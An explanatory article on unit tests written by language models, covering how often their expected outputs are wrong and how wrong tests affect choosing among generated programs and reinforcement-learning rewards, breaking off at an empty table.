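# Unit tests written by language models: deriving the expected output before writing the test

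## What is a generated unit test, and how does it score a program?

A unit test is a small automatic check that runs a piece of code on one fixed input and compares the result with the output the code should give. Programmers have long written these tests by hand. Researchers now also have large language models write them, mostly to judge programs written by language models. Hand-written tests are in short supply. HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 Python exercises, has about eight tests per exercise, and MBPP, a similar set, has about three, according to *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). A model can add hundreds more for any exercise, but Li and Yuan (2024), in *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators*, found that model-written tests are often wrong when the problems are hard.

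A coding problem describes which inputs to a function are legal and what output the function must produce for each. A generated test for that problem is an input and an expected output, both written by a model. In Python, it is often a single line such as `assert f([5, 1, 2, 3]) == 8`, which raises an error unless the function f returns 8 for that list. Chen and colleagues count a program as passing if it runs on the input without an error and its output matches the expected one. *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead bundles several input-output pairs into one unit test, and a program has to get every pair right to pass.

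*Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) defines a unit test as valid if the problem description allows its input and every correct program returns its expected output for that input. By this definition, if a problem accepts several answers to the same input, that input has no valid test. Nobody can run every correct program, so researchers run one reference solution, which they assume is correct.

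The check is reliable only if that program is correct. Li and Yuan found that some of the solutions supplied with LeetCode-hard, the harder of their two problem sets, were missing or faulty, so they collected replacements by hand. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used programs written by another model as the reference solutions for three of their five benchmarks. Each program had passed all of the benchmark's own tests.

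### An array to cut in three

In one exercise from the practice site LeetCode, a program is given an array, meaning a list of whole numbers, to cut into three contiguous parts. The cost of each part is its first element, and the program must return the smallest possible total cost. The statement in Doocs' *3010. Divide an Array Into Subarrays With Minimum Cost I* limits the array to between 3 and 50 numbers, each from 1 to 50.

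For [5, 1, 2, 3] there are three ways to cut:

- [5], [1], [2, 3] costs 5 + 1 + 2 = 8
- [5], [1, 2], [3] costs 5 + 1 + 3 = 9
- [5, 1], [2], [3] costs 5 + 2 + 3 = 10

The answer is 8. In any array, the first part begins with the first element, so that element is always in the total. The other two parts can begin at any two of the remaining positions. The smallest total is therefore the first element plus the two smallest of the rest, which the reference solution on the Doocs page computes in one pass through the array.

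Suppose a programmer or a model only partly understands the shortcut and writes a program that adds the three smallest elements, regardless of position. For [5, 1, 2, 3] it returns 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. No legal cut has a cost of 6, because the first element, 5, is always part of the cost.

### Why the output is the hard half

The input of a test only has to be legal. Any list of 3 to 50 numbers between 1 and 50 will do, and a model can write one with little reasoning about the problem. It can still write an illegal input, such as [5, 1], which is too short to cut in three and makes the Python reference solution return infinity. But such mistakes are a minor problem. Li and Yuan sorted the wrong tests in their experiments by the error each one raised when run on the reference solution. Most were mismatches between the expected output and the real one. Only a small fraction were timeouts or crashes,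 which often come from illegal inputs.

The model has to solve the problem for a given input before it can state the output. An array of four numbers has 3 possible cuts, an array of ten has 36, and an array of fifty has 1,176. A test writer must go through all of them unless it knows the shortcut, in which case it has already solved the exercise. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. A test needs an independent source for the right answer, and often the only such source is another correct program.

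Wang and colleagues argue that working out the expected output is easier than it sounds, because a test needs the answer to only one instance, which the test writer chooses, whereas a program needs a method that works for all of them. Someone who doesn't know the shortcut can still cut a list of four numbers by hand. That seems right for this exercise, but Prasad and colleagues found that the inputs most likely to expose a fault tend to be awkward edge cases, whose outputs models have more trouble predicting. A model that always picks easy inputs will write correct tests that catch few faults.

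### Two ways for a test to fail its purpose

A useful test lets correct programs through and stops faulty ones. With one correct and one faulty program for the array exercise, all four combinations can occur:

| Test | First element plus two smallest of the rest (correct) | Three smallest elements (faulty) |
|---|---|---|
| [5, 1, 2, 3] → 8 | passes | fails |
| [1, 2, 3, 12] → 6 | passes | passes |
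| [5, 1, 2, 3] → 6 | fails | passes |
| [5, 1, 2, 3] → 7 | fails | fails |

Only the test in the top row passes the correct program and fails the faulty one. The tests that expect 6 or 7 for [5, 1, 2, 3] have the wrong output, and both reject the correct program, which is a false negative. The test that expects 6 also accepts the faulty program, which is a false positive. Chen and colleagues call a test "toxic" when the reference solution fails it and at least one of the programs under comparison passes it. A model could easily write the test that expects 6, since the same misreading that produced the faulty program would also produce that output.

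The test [1, 2, 3, 12] → 6 is correct, and it is the first example in the problem statement. It fails to separate the two programs because its first element is among the three smallest, and the faulty rule gives the right answer in every such case. Even a model trained to write demanding tests can produce a test with this weakness. For the same exercise, the model of Wang and colleagues produced [2, 3, 4, 1] with a correct expected output of 6, and the program that adds the three smallest elements also returns 6.

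Two measures distinguish these failures, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Output accuracy is the share of generated tests whose expected output matches the reference solution. Discriminating power is how often a faulty program fails a correct test. Wang and colleagues use the complement of discriminating power, the probability that a faulty program passes a correct test.

Output accuracy is simple to compute with a reference solution, but discriminating power depends on which faulty programs the researchers try. The test [2, 3, 4, 1] → 6 does not catch a program that adds the three smallest elements, but it catches one that adds the first three, which returns 9. Li and Yuan had a separate model write 20 faulty programs for each HumanEval problem and counted how many failed the whole set of generated tests. Their count includes failures on incorrect tests, so wrong expected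 outputs can inflate it. Prasad and colleagues avoid this by ignoring the expected output. Their "attack rate" is the share of generated inputs on which the faulty program and the reference solution disagree. They also built a harder collection from faulty programs that pass between 50% and 95% of a problem's tests, reasoning that subtle faults are the ones worth catching.

Line coverage, an older measure, is the share of a program's lines that a test runs. It is a weak guide to discriminating power. For example, the input [1, 2, 3, 12] runs every line inside the Python reference function, but the faulty program still passes.

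### Choosing among programs

Language models often write at least one correct program in many attempts, even when they don't reliably write one on the first. Chen and colleagues report that in 2022 an early version of OpenAI's Codex solved 33.5% of the HumanEval exercises with a single attempt, while at least one of 100 attempts was correct for 77.4% of them. Best-of-N selection is used because of this gap. It samples N programs, runs them all on the same tests, and keeps the one that passes the most. The results form a grid with a row for each program and a column for each test, and a program's score is the number of passes in its row. Ma and colleagues used this method with up to 200 programs and 100 generated tests per problem.

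*CodeT* was an early and influential version with a more elaborate score. The same model wrote the programs and the tests. Chen and colleagues prompted it for tests with the problem, an empty function body and the word "assert", and it wrote inputs and outputs with no working in between. They then grouped programs that passed exactly the same tests, and scored each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they passed. In their illustration, two programs that pass the same three tests score 6, which ranks them above a lone program that passes four tests and scores 4. The idea is that correct programs behave alike, while faulty ones tend to go wrong in different ways. With the strongest Codex model of the time, the chosen program was correct on 65.8% of HumanEval exercises, compared with 47.0% for a random pick. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence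 Partitioning* (2026) still uses the method as a baseline, with a prompt that asks only for assert lines. How much wrong tests harm the choice depends on which programs they favour.

### Tests as a training signal

The other use of tests is in reinforcement learning, where a model writes programs, receives a score for each, and is then adjusted to make high-scoring programs more likely. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) report in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* that scores from running tests are the dominant kind of reward in recent work on code. They also point out that these scores are coarse, because code that does not parse gets the same zero as code that runs and fails every test.

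There are two common rules for turning test results into a reward. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, write the pass rate of a program on K tests as

r = (number of tests passed) / K

and use it directly as the reward. The all-or-nothing rule gives 1 if r = 1 and 0 otherwise.

What a reward does to the model depends on the training algorithm, and much work on code uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem the model samples a group of programs, known as rollouts. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each rollout's score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

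advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the rollout's text more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to estimate what score to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO runs often draw far more samples per problem than other methods do, because a score counts only in comparison with the others in its group. Li and colleagues drew 16, and *DeepSeekMath* drew 64.

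Suppose a group has three rollouts for the array exercise: the correct program, the program that adds the first three elements, and the program that adds the three smallest. Suppose the tests are [5, 1, 2, 3] → 8, [1, 2, 3, 12] → 6 and [10, 3, 1, 1] → 12, all of them correct.

| Rollout | Tests passed | Pass rate | Advantage (pass rate) | All-or-nothing | Advantage (all-or-nothing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
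| Correct program | 3 of 3 | 1 | +1.22 | 1 | +1.41 |
| First three elements | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Three smallest elements | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −1.22 | 0 | −0.71 |

If every rollout in a group has the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Under the all-or-nothing rule, this happens whenever a problem is too hard for any rollout to pass all the tests. The main argument for using the pass rate instead is that it can still rank the failed rollouts.

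Li and colleagues trained three models with GRPO, and one of them also with a related algorithm, changing only whether the reward was the pass rate or all-or-nothing. The pass rate gave a richer signal, with three or more distinct values in 77.5% of the groups that had any difference in score, but it did not reliably make the models better at programming. One 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO solved 40.9% of the test problems in a single attempt after pass-rate training and 40.6% after all-or-nothing training. For Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, the figures were 44.2% and 46.4%. These runs used the benchmarks' own tests, many of them already checked against reference solutions, so they don't show how the two rewards compare when some expected outputs are wrong.

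Their explanation is that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being right. The array exercise is a small example. The program that adds the three smallest elements is one correction away from the reference solution but passes only one of the three tests, while the program that adds the first three elements passes two, even though it does not compute a minimum.

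## How often is the expected output of a directly written test wrong?

The error rate depends mainly on the model and the difficulty of the problem. In 2024, when GPT-4 wrote tests without writing out its reasoning first, it got about one in six expected outputs wrong on easy exercises and about two in five wrong on hard ones. In 2026, a small model that also skipped the reasoning still got about half wrong on competition problems.

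### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

The 2024 figures come from Li and Yuan, who tested four models on the 164 HumanEval exercises and on 39 hard LeetCode problems. They removed the few sample inputs and outputs that problem statements usually include, because a model can copy them. Their prompt told the model to write each test as a single-line assert statement, which left no room to work out the expected output. They kept up to five distinct tests per problem and ran each one on the reference solution. In a second version of the prompt, they added an example set of tests for an unrelated function that finds a median.

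| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval, with demonstration | LeetCode-hard | LeetCode-hard, with demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarChat | 37.4% | 41.1% | 9.7% | 12.3% |
| CodeLlama | 51.8% | 67.1% | 23.1% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.0% | 74.0% | 26.7% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4 | 84.0% | 84.6% | 59.0% | 57.9% |

These are shares of correct tests. Every model did much worse on the hard problems. The demonstration helped GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama but made almost no difference to GPT-4, whose two LeetCode scores differ by only two tests.

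The table probably understates how often the models at the bottom wrote correct tests. All the percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 820 or 195, the most tests the models could have supplied, so missing tests seem to count as wrong. This hardly affects GPT-4's figures, because it nearly always wrote enough tests. StarChat often wrote too few on the hard problems, so the tests it did write were right more often than its row suggests.

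Among the incorrect tests, mismatched outputs far outnumbered crashes and timeouts. If the models had mainly struggled to choose legal inputs, many more tests should have crashed the reference solution. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for GPT-4 on HumanEval. When GPT-4 was given only the problem description, 99.3% of its incorrect tests had a wrong output and 0.7% had a wrong input.

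The count of mismatches can include some illegal inputs, because an illegal input doesn't always cause a crash. In the array exercise, the reference solution returns infinity for the illegal input [5, 1], so a test that expects 6 would count as a mismatch. Even so, the imbalance is large enough to support Li and Yuan's conclusion that the models' weak point was working out the answer. That conclusion led them to build TestChain, which uses a Python interpreter to do the calculation.

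### When the prompt contains the program

Programmers often want tests for existing code, in which case the prompt contains the program as well as the description. The model can then get an expected output by tracing the program instead of solving the problem, which helps if the program is correct.

Siddiq, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Generate JUnit Tests*, gave three models a correct program for each of 160 HumanEval exercises in Java and asked for ten tests. Codex and StarCoder had to continue a half-written test file, and GPT-3.5 was told to generate only source code, so the models could write out their working only in code comments. Depending on the model, 52% to 81% of test files were correct, meaning that every test in the file passed. GPT-3.5, which had the lowest score, wrote nearly nine tests per file. If a model got each test right 93% of the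 time, independently, only about half of its nine-test files would be entirely correct. At least one test passed in 81% to 92% of files.

Other parts of the design favoured the models. Siddiq and colleagues left out about a fifth of the files from GPT-3.5 and StarCoder because they would not compile even after automatic repairs. Each exercise description also contained about eight sample inputs and outputs, which the models often repeated as tests. When the researchers removed the samples, the share of correct files fell for every model. On 47 open-source Java projects, 52% of StarCoder's files were correct, compared with 7% of GPT-3.5's.

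If the program in the prompt has a bug, the model can give the program's wrong output as the expected output. For example, given the program that adds the three smallest elements, a model may trace the code on [5, 1, 2, 3] and write 6 instead of 8. The faulty program then passes the test.

Huang and colleagues measured how much this matters with eleven models, including GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models. They used exercises from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, a collection of harder problems, and kept only those that at least one model had got wrong, so that a realistic faulty program was available. The prompt showed the form of an assert line and told the model to put its tests in a code block. It did not ask for working, and the researchers discarded any text outside the block. The average shares of correct tests were:

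| What the prompt contained | HumanEval | MBPP | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 78.3% | 71.9% | 67.1% |
| Description and correct program | 80.4% | 75.4% | 66.0% |
| Description and faulty program | 57.1% | 46.3% | 37.9% |
| Faulty program only | 57.2% | 46.1% | 37.6% |

Adding a correct program to the description changed accuracy by only a few points, while adding a faulty one cut it by 21 to 29 points. The last two rows are almost the same, so on average the description didn't help once the prompt included a faulty program. Anyone unsure whether a program is correct would do better to leave it out.

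A faulty program might lower a model's accuracy by confusing it, even if the model doesn't copy the bug. To check for copying, Huang and colleagues ran the tests on the faulty programs. Of the tests written from a faulty program alone, 34.8% passed that program, compared with 26.3% of tests written from the correct one. For GPT-4 Turbo on APPS the gap was much wider, 55.5% against 29.6%. The models clearly copied some bugs, but copying can't explain all the errors. About 53% of the tests written from faulty programs were wrong, and only 35% passed the faulty program, so at least a third of the wrong tests had some other fault.

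The models' accuracy was about 17 points lower for faulty programs than for correct ones when the code came from elsewhere, and about 9 points lower when the model had written the code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reports a later experiment in which tests written from faulty code caught about 14% of faults instead of 25%.

### What counts as a wrong output

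In all these figures, an expected output counts as wrong if it differs from the output of one reference solution. This works if the input is valid and the problem allows exactly one answer for it.

An illegal input has no correct output. Another correct program for the array exercise could crash on [5, 1] or return 6, because the problem doesn't specify a result for arrays that short. A test with this input therefore counts as right or wrong depending on which program the researchers chose.

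*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) examined generated inputs for competition problems that had several independently written programs, all accepted as correct by the benchmark. The study selected the inputs that seemed best at exposing faulty programs when a single accepted program served as the reference, then ran them on the other accepted programs. On many of these inputs, another accepted program failed or gave a different answer. Two doctoral students in software engineering judged 300 of the disputed inputs without seeing what any program had done. Weighted to represent all the disputed inputs, both students called 94.4% invalid and 3.6% valid. Disagreement between accepted programs therefore usually means that the input is invalid, but when the input is valid, an accepted program may have an undiscovered bug.

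Some problems have several right answers for the same valid input. If the array exercise asked for the lowest-cost cut rather than its cost, both [5], [1], [2, 2] and [5], [1, 2], [2] would be right for [5, 1, 2, 2], since each has a cost of 8. A reference solution returns only one of them, so a test that expects the other would count as wrong. Competition sites use a program called a special checker to decide whether an answer to such a problem is acceptable. Liang and colleagues left these problems out, so their accuracy figures apply only to problems with a single right answer.

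In other cases the problem statement is unclear. If the array exercise did not give a minimum length, a model might reasonably decide that an array of two numbers has no valid cut and should return 0. The reference solution would return a different value, but the statement would be at fault. Sample inputs and outputs often settle such questions. Removing them, as Li and Yuan did, stops models from copying them but may also make some problems ambiguous. This ambiguity may explain part of the drop that Siddiq and colleagues saw.

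Yes/no problems have the opposite effect and make a model look better than it is. One HumanEval exercise asks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The only possible outputs are True and False, so a coin flip is right half the time. Suppose a model can work out 60% of outputs and guesses the rest. On yes/no problems it scores

60% + 40% / 2 = 80%

while on problems where the answer could be any whole number, its guesses rarely succeed and it stays close to 60%. It can do better still if most of the inputs that come to mind have the same answer. Li and Yuan report a single average over both kinds of problem, so their HumanEval scores probably overstate how often the models worked out the answer. A lucky guess still makes a correct test, of course. The trouble is that the score then says little about how the same model will do on problems with a wider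 range of answers.

### Results for newer models

Liang and colleagues also ran the recent experiment most like Li and Yuan's. They gave two small open models a problem statement with up to three sample tests and asked for at most three new tests in a strict data format, which kept the models from writing out their reasoning. For the newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, they switched off the thinking mode, so it couldn't reason before answering. They checked the expected outputs only for inputs on which all the accepted programs gave the same output.

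Qwen3.5-9B was right 58.9% of the time on the problems Liang and colleagues had used to develop their method, and 50.1% of the time on a separate set of 114. The older model, a lightly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, was right 44.2% and 27.8% of the time. These figures overstate accuracy because the rule removes most illegal and ambiguous inputs before the count. On the separate set, only 5% of Qwen3.5-9B's answers consisted entirely of tests with an agreed input and the right output. Liang and colleagues concluded that it makes too many errors to supply the expected outputs for a reward.

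Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, counted wrong outputs and crashes separately for several models. On 542 LeetCode problems, 25.1% of GPT-4o's tests ran but expected the wrong output, and 2.8% crashed. On an extended version of HumanEval, the figures were 17.2% and 2.0%. Wrong outputs far outnumbered crashes, as Li and Yuan also found, but this doesn't hold for every model. On LeetCode, 27.6% of the open model Qwen3-32B's tests had wrong outputs and 23.2% crashed. Shi and colleagues asked for the tests in a final code block, so the models could work out the outputs first but didn't have to. Each test contains several assertions, about five or six for GPT-4o. If one wrong assertion fails the whole test, the error rate for single outputs is lower than these figures.

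The strongest models with a comparable measurement are those that Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *VIBEPASS*, tested in March 2026. They showed twelve models a problem and a faulty program, told them that it was faulty, and asked for a test to expose the fault. The 76 problems were hard ones that most of a group of three earlier models had failed to solve. A separate program checked whether each input was legal, and a reference solution checked the output. The last column of this table is the second divided by the first:

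| Model | Legal input | Legal input and correct output | Correct outputs among legal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.4% | 92.5% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4% | 80.4% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4% | 82.1% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89.6% | 69.4% | 77% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 66.5% | 49.1% | 74% |
| Average of all twelve | 86.4% | 78.1% | 90% |

On average, 13.6% of the tests had an illegal input and 8.3% had a legal input with a wrong output, which reverses the pattern in the older studies. Part of the reason may be the separate checker, which catches illegal inputs that a reference solution would accept. The task also encourages extreme inputs, which are more likely to exceed a limit. The output accuracy of 93% to 97% on problems this hard is far above what GPT-4 achieved in 2024.

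However, many of the twelve models are reasoning models, which can work through a problem before they answer, so the experiment does not measure how well they would do if they wrote the expected output directly.

Scores are much lower on real software projects, but mostly for reasons other than a wrong expected output. Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues (2026), in *XREPOTEST*, had 14 models write tests for 3,642 functions from projects in Rust, Go, Julia, PHP and Ruby. When the prompt contained only the function and its class signature, the best score in any language was 26.9%, for Claude 4.5 Sonnet in PHP. GPT-5.2 scored 25.8% in Go and 12.2% in Rust. Even with the right expected output, a test can't pass unless it compiles and uses the project's own code correctly. In most of the languages, the most common failure was calling a nonexistent function or misusing an existing one.

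As those other errors become rarer, more wrong outputs show up. In Go, 22.5% of the samples passed and 20.0% failed because of their logic or assertions. When the prompt contained the whole source file, 31.6% passed and 24.3% failed for those reasons. Le Quang and colleagues used one standard prompt format for all models, so these results don't show what would have changed if the models had first worked out the expected output in writing.

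Some evidence suggests that the newest models in these studies write better tests for real projects. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) includes a review of tests that Claude models wrote for the software project Quay. The review found critical flaws in 24 of 233 tests (10.3%) by Opus 4.5 and earlier models, and in 8 of 214 (3.7%) by Opus 4.6 and later models. It graded qualities such as whether a test checks what its author intended, so these percentages are not rates of wrong expected outputs.

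There appears to be no published measurement of how often the strongest models of late 2026 get the expected output right when they write tests without reasoning first. The results of Bansal and colleagues suggest that such models would seldom get an output wrong if they could reason first. Their accuracy without reasoning is harder to guess, because the only recent figures for that condition come from much smaller models.

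## How does a wrong expected output mislead the choice between programs?

A test with a wrong expected output changes the choice between programs only if a faulty program returns the same wrong answer. Most problems allow many wrong answers, so this is fairly rare, and best-of-N selection can work even when most tests are wrong. It works much worse on yes/no problems, or when the test writer and the programmer misunderstand the problem in the same way.

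### The condition for picking the correct program

Wang and colleagues derived a condition for the simplest case, in which one correct program and one faulty program run on the same generated tests and the one with more passes wins. The result depends on three probabilities:

- p_u is the output accuracy, the chance that a test's expected output is right.
- p_01 is the chance that the faulty program passes a correct test.
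- p_00 is the chance that the faulty program passes a wrong test.

The correct program needs no probabilities of its own, because it passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. Give each test a score of +1 if only the correct program passes, −1 if only the faulty program passes, and 0 if the two programs get the same result:

| Expected output | Faulty program | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
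| Right | fails | +1 | p_u(1 − p_01) |
| Right | passes | 0 | p_u × p_01 |
| Wrong | passes | −1 | (1 − p_u)p_00 |
| Wrong | fails | 0 | (1 − p_u)(1 − p_00) |

The average score per test is therefore

μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00

The correct program's lead is the sum of the scores over m tests. If the tests are independent, the law of large numbers implies that the lead divided by m approaches μ as m grows. The chance that the correct program wins then approaches 1 if μ is positive and 0 if μ is negative, so extra tests make the choice worse when μ is negative. When μ is zero, the choice is no better than a coin toss.

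To find out how quickly this happens, Wang and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. For positive μ, it gives

P(correct program wins) ≥ 1 − exp(−μ²m/8)

Applying the same inequality more tightly replaces the 8 with a 2, which cuts the number of tests needed for a given guarantee to a quarter. With either constant, halving μ quadruples the number of tests needed.

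Wang and colleagues measured p_01 = 36.5% and p_00 = 9.1% for a model that they had trained with an estimate of μ as its reward. With these values, and with a coin toss to settle ties, the chance of picking the correct program is:

| Output accuracy | μ | 1 test | 10 tests | 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.05 | 47% | 32% | 5% |
| 12.5% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | +0.05 | 53% | 64% | 89% |
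| 50% | +0.27 | 64% | 94% | over 99.9% |

Compared with these exact figures, the bounds greatly overestimate how many tests are needed. At 50% accuracy, the published bound requires 324 tests to guarantee a 95% chance of success and the tighter one requires 81, although ten tests already give a 94% chance.

### How accurate the tests have to be

Setting μ to zero and solving for p_u gives the break-even accuracy:

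p_u = p_00 / (1 − p_01 + p_00)

For the measured values, the break-even point is 0.091 / (0.635 + 0.091), or about 12.5%, so a tester that gets seven out of eight outputs wrong would still be just accurate enough. Wang and colleagues also trained a version with a simpler reward, based only on whether the correct programs passed. Its tests had p_01 = 42.2% and p_00 = 14.7%, which puts the break-even point at 20%.

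Yes/no problems need far better tests. A wrong test on such a problem expects the opposite of the right answer, which is exactly what a faulty program returns whenever it errs. Suppose the faulty program errs on 63.5% of inputs, so that it passes 36.5% of correct tests as before. If the wrong tests use similar inputs, it passes 63.5% of them, and

μ = 0.635p_u − 0.635(1 − p_u) = 0.635(2p_u − 1)

The break-even accuracy is then 50%, no matter how often the program errs. A tester could reach 50% by tossing a coin, and its tests would give no information about which program is right.

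Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, give a more cautious condition. They write α for the share of tests with a wrong expected output, and δ for the share of tests that are correct and make a given faulty program fail. If there are several faulty programs, δ refers to the one that is hardest to catch. When δ is greater than α, the chance of choosing a faulty program from N candidates with K tests is at most

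(N − 1) × exp(−K(δ − α)²/2)

The proof compares a correct program with one faulty program at a time. On average, each test adds at least δ − α to the correct program's lead. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the chance that the correct program ends up without a lead, and adding up this chance over at most N − 1 faulty programs gives the bound. The proof assumes that the tests are independent, that their inputs are legal, and that at least one candidate is correct.

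In the notation of Wang and colleagues, α is 1 − p_u and δ is p_u(1 − p_01). The condition δ > α is therefore the same as μ > 0 with p_00 set to 100%. It treats every wrong test as a pass for the faulty program, because Xu and colleagues make no assumption about how often the two wrong answers coincide. With p_01 at 36.5%, the required accuracy rises to 61%:

| Case | p_01 | p_00 | Break-even accuracy |
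|---|---|---|---|
| Measured values | 36.5% | 9.1% | 12.5% |
| Yes/no problem | 36.5% | 63.5% | 50% |
| Faulty program passes every wrong test | 36.5% | 100% | 61% |

A tester that meets the stricter condition is safe for any value of p_00, but one that doesn't may still work well. For example, at 50% accuracy and the measured values, α is 50% and δ is only 32%, yet choosing with ten tests gives the correct program 94% of the time.

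The factor N − 1 appears because the correct program has to beat every faulty program, and each additional faulty program is another chance for the correct one to lose. Ma and colleagues found that adding candidates usually improved the final choice, since more of them were correct, but made the results worse in one of their settings.

### When the tester and the programmer make the same mistake

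p_00 is low only if the tester and the programmer make different mistakes. If both misread the array exercise as asking for the sum of the three smallest elements, the faulty program passes the test [5, 1, 2, 3] → 6 and the correct one fails it.

Suppose the tester always makes this mistake and uses random lists of four different numbers as test inputs. The two rules disagree only when the first number is the largest, which happens in a quarter of such lists. The tester's output accuracy is therefore 75%, well above every break-even point in the table. But both programs pass every test with a correct expected output, and only the faulty program passes the tests with a wrong one. With p_01 and p_00 both at 100%, μ is −0.25 and the break-even accuracy is 100%. In a set of ten tests, there is a 94% chance that at least one expected output is wrong, and one is enough for the faulty program to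 pass more tests than the correct program.

The faulty program can win even if the tester doesn't misread the problem every time. If the tester misreads it in 60% of its attempts, 85% of its tests are still correct. But of every 100 tests, about 10 favour the correct program and 15 favour the faulty one, so the faulty program wins in the long run. On the lists where the two rules disagree, the program that matches the tester's more common reading of the problem passes more tests. Drawing more tests from the same model makes that result more certain.

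This doesn't contradict the theorem, which holds for any fixed pair of programs as long as the tests are independent draws. But it would be a mistake to apply a value of p_00 averaged over many problems to a problem that the model tends to misread. Also, when a model writes several tests in one response, one misreading can spoil all of them. Those tests are not independent, so a hundred of them may provide only as much evidence as a few independent tests.

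Mistakes can also pass directly from program to test. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, studied this with five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model wrote ten programs for every exercise in three benchmarks. For each exercise, the researchers kept the faulty program that failed the fewest of the benchmark's tests, excluding programs that failed more than half. They asked the same model for tests, either in a conversation that already contained the faulty program as the model's own answer or in a new one with only the problem description. A fault counted as caught if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. Depending on the model, tests from the new conversation caught 8 to 18 percentage points more of the faults.

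The expected outputs, rather than the inputs, seem to explain why tests written from the description alone caught more faults. These tests were often less likely than other tests to reach the faulty behaviour. Tests written with the program in view more often used an input on which the program went wrong but failed to state the right output for it. Neither the number of tests nor the share of lines they ran explained the difference. Konstantinou and colleagues did not measure output accuracy directly, so their evidence that the expected outputs were responsible is indirect.

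Telling the models to reason about the expected behaviour before writing tests helped little when the prompt contained the faulty program. The resulting tests still caught 10 to 26 points fewer faults than tests written from the description alone.

Some best-of-N systems show the tester a candidate program, and the tester may copy that program's bugs into the expected output. Ma and colleagues present the program as the "corresponding code answer", which may encourage the tester to treat it as correct. Xu and colleagues warn the tester that the code may contain logic errors and ask for a test that would expose them. They also write a separate test for each candidate, so a copied bug helps only the programs that share it, but this gives little protection if most candidates have the same bug.

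### Gains from more tests

Ma and colleagues found that more tests helped with every combination of models they tried on HumanEval Plus, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests. When GPT-4o wrote the tests, increasing them to as many as 100 per problem raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B's programs by about 11 points and that of the stronger Llama3-70B's by 5. Gemma-2-27B's tests were much less useful than Llama3.1-70B's with only one test per problem, but about equally useful with 100.

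The gains were larger on harder problems, as the theorem would predict if μ is positive but small on them. In the earlier table, a tester with 50% accuracy gains little after ten tests, while one with 20% accuracy improves from 64% with ten tests to 89% with a hundred. Ma and colleagues left out problems that none of the sampled programs solved, because no choice of program could help.

CodeRM-8B is a small test-writing model trained on examples produced by Llama3.1-70B. With 100 tests per problem, it raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B on HumanEval Plus from 53.6% to 72.0%, and that of GPT-4o-mini from 83.0% to 86.4%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, Llama3-8B improved from 12.0% to 15.2% and GPT-4o-mini from 34.8% to 39.2%.

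Ma and colleagues measured the quality of the tests by using them to accept or reject programs. A single test accepts the programs that pass it. A set of 100 tests accepts only the program or programs that pass the most tests.

| Tester | Tests | Judgements that were right | Faulty programs among those accepted | Correct programs among those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 1 | 60.0% | 13.7% | 46.1% |
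| Llama3.1-8B | 100 | 74.2% | 20.4% | 30.6% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 1 | 73.7% | 11.1% | 34.5% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 100 | 78.3% | 17.2% | 26.0% |
| CodeRM-8B | 1 | 69.6% | 11.2% | 38.6% |
| CodeRM-8B | 100 | 80.5% | 16.5% | 22.7% |

Programs that passed a single test were usually correct, but failing one was much weaker evidence that a program was wrong. More than a third of the programs that a single CodeRM-8B test rejected were correct. This would be expected if wrong expected outputs often fail correct programs but seldom match the outputs of faulty ones. The last two columns also depend on what share of the programs were correct, so they don't give the values of p_01 or p_00.

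A single test by Llama3.1-70B was more reliable for judging programs than one by CodeRM-8B, but with 100 tests from each model, CodeRM-8B's were more reliable. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because CodeRM-8B writes more varied tests. Near-copies of a test add little, even if the test is good.

### Untrained models choosing among their own programs

Xu and colleagues measured how well two models could select programs using their own tests, without any prior training in writing tests. The models were the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. Both reason at length before they answer, so they did not write the tests directly. Each model wrote 16 programs per problem on TACO, a collection of competition problems, and 32 on LiveCodeBench, with one test for each program. For comparison, a reward model trained to score answers without running them chose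 from the same programs.

| Model and benchmark | Random pick | Chosen by own tests | Chosen by reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
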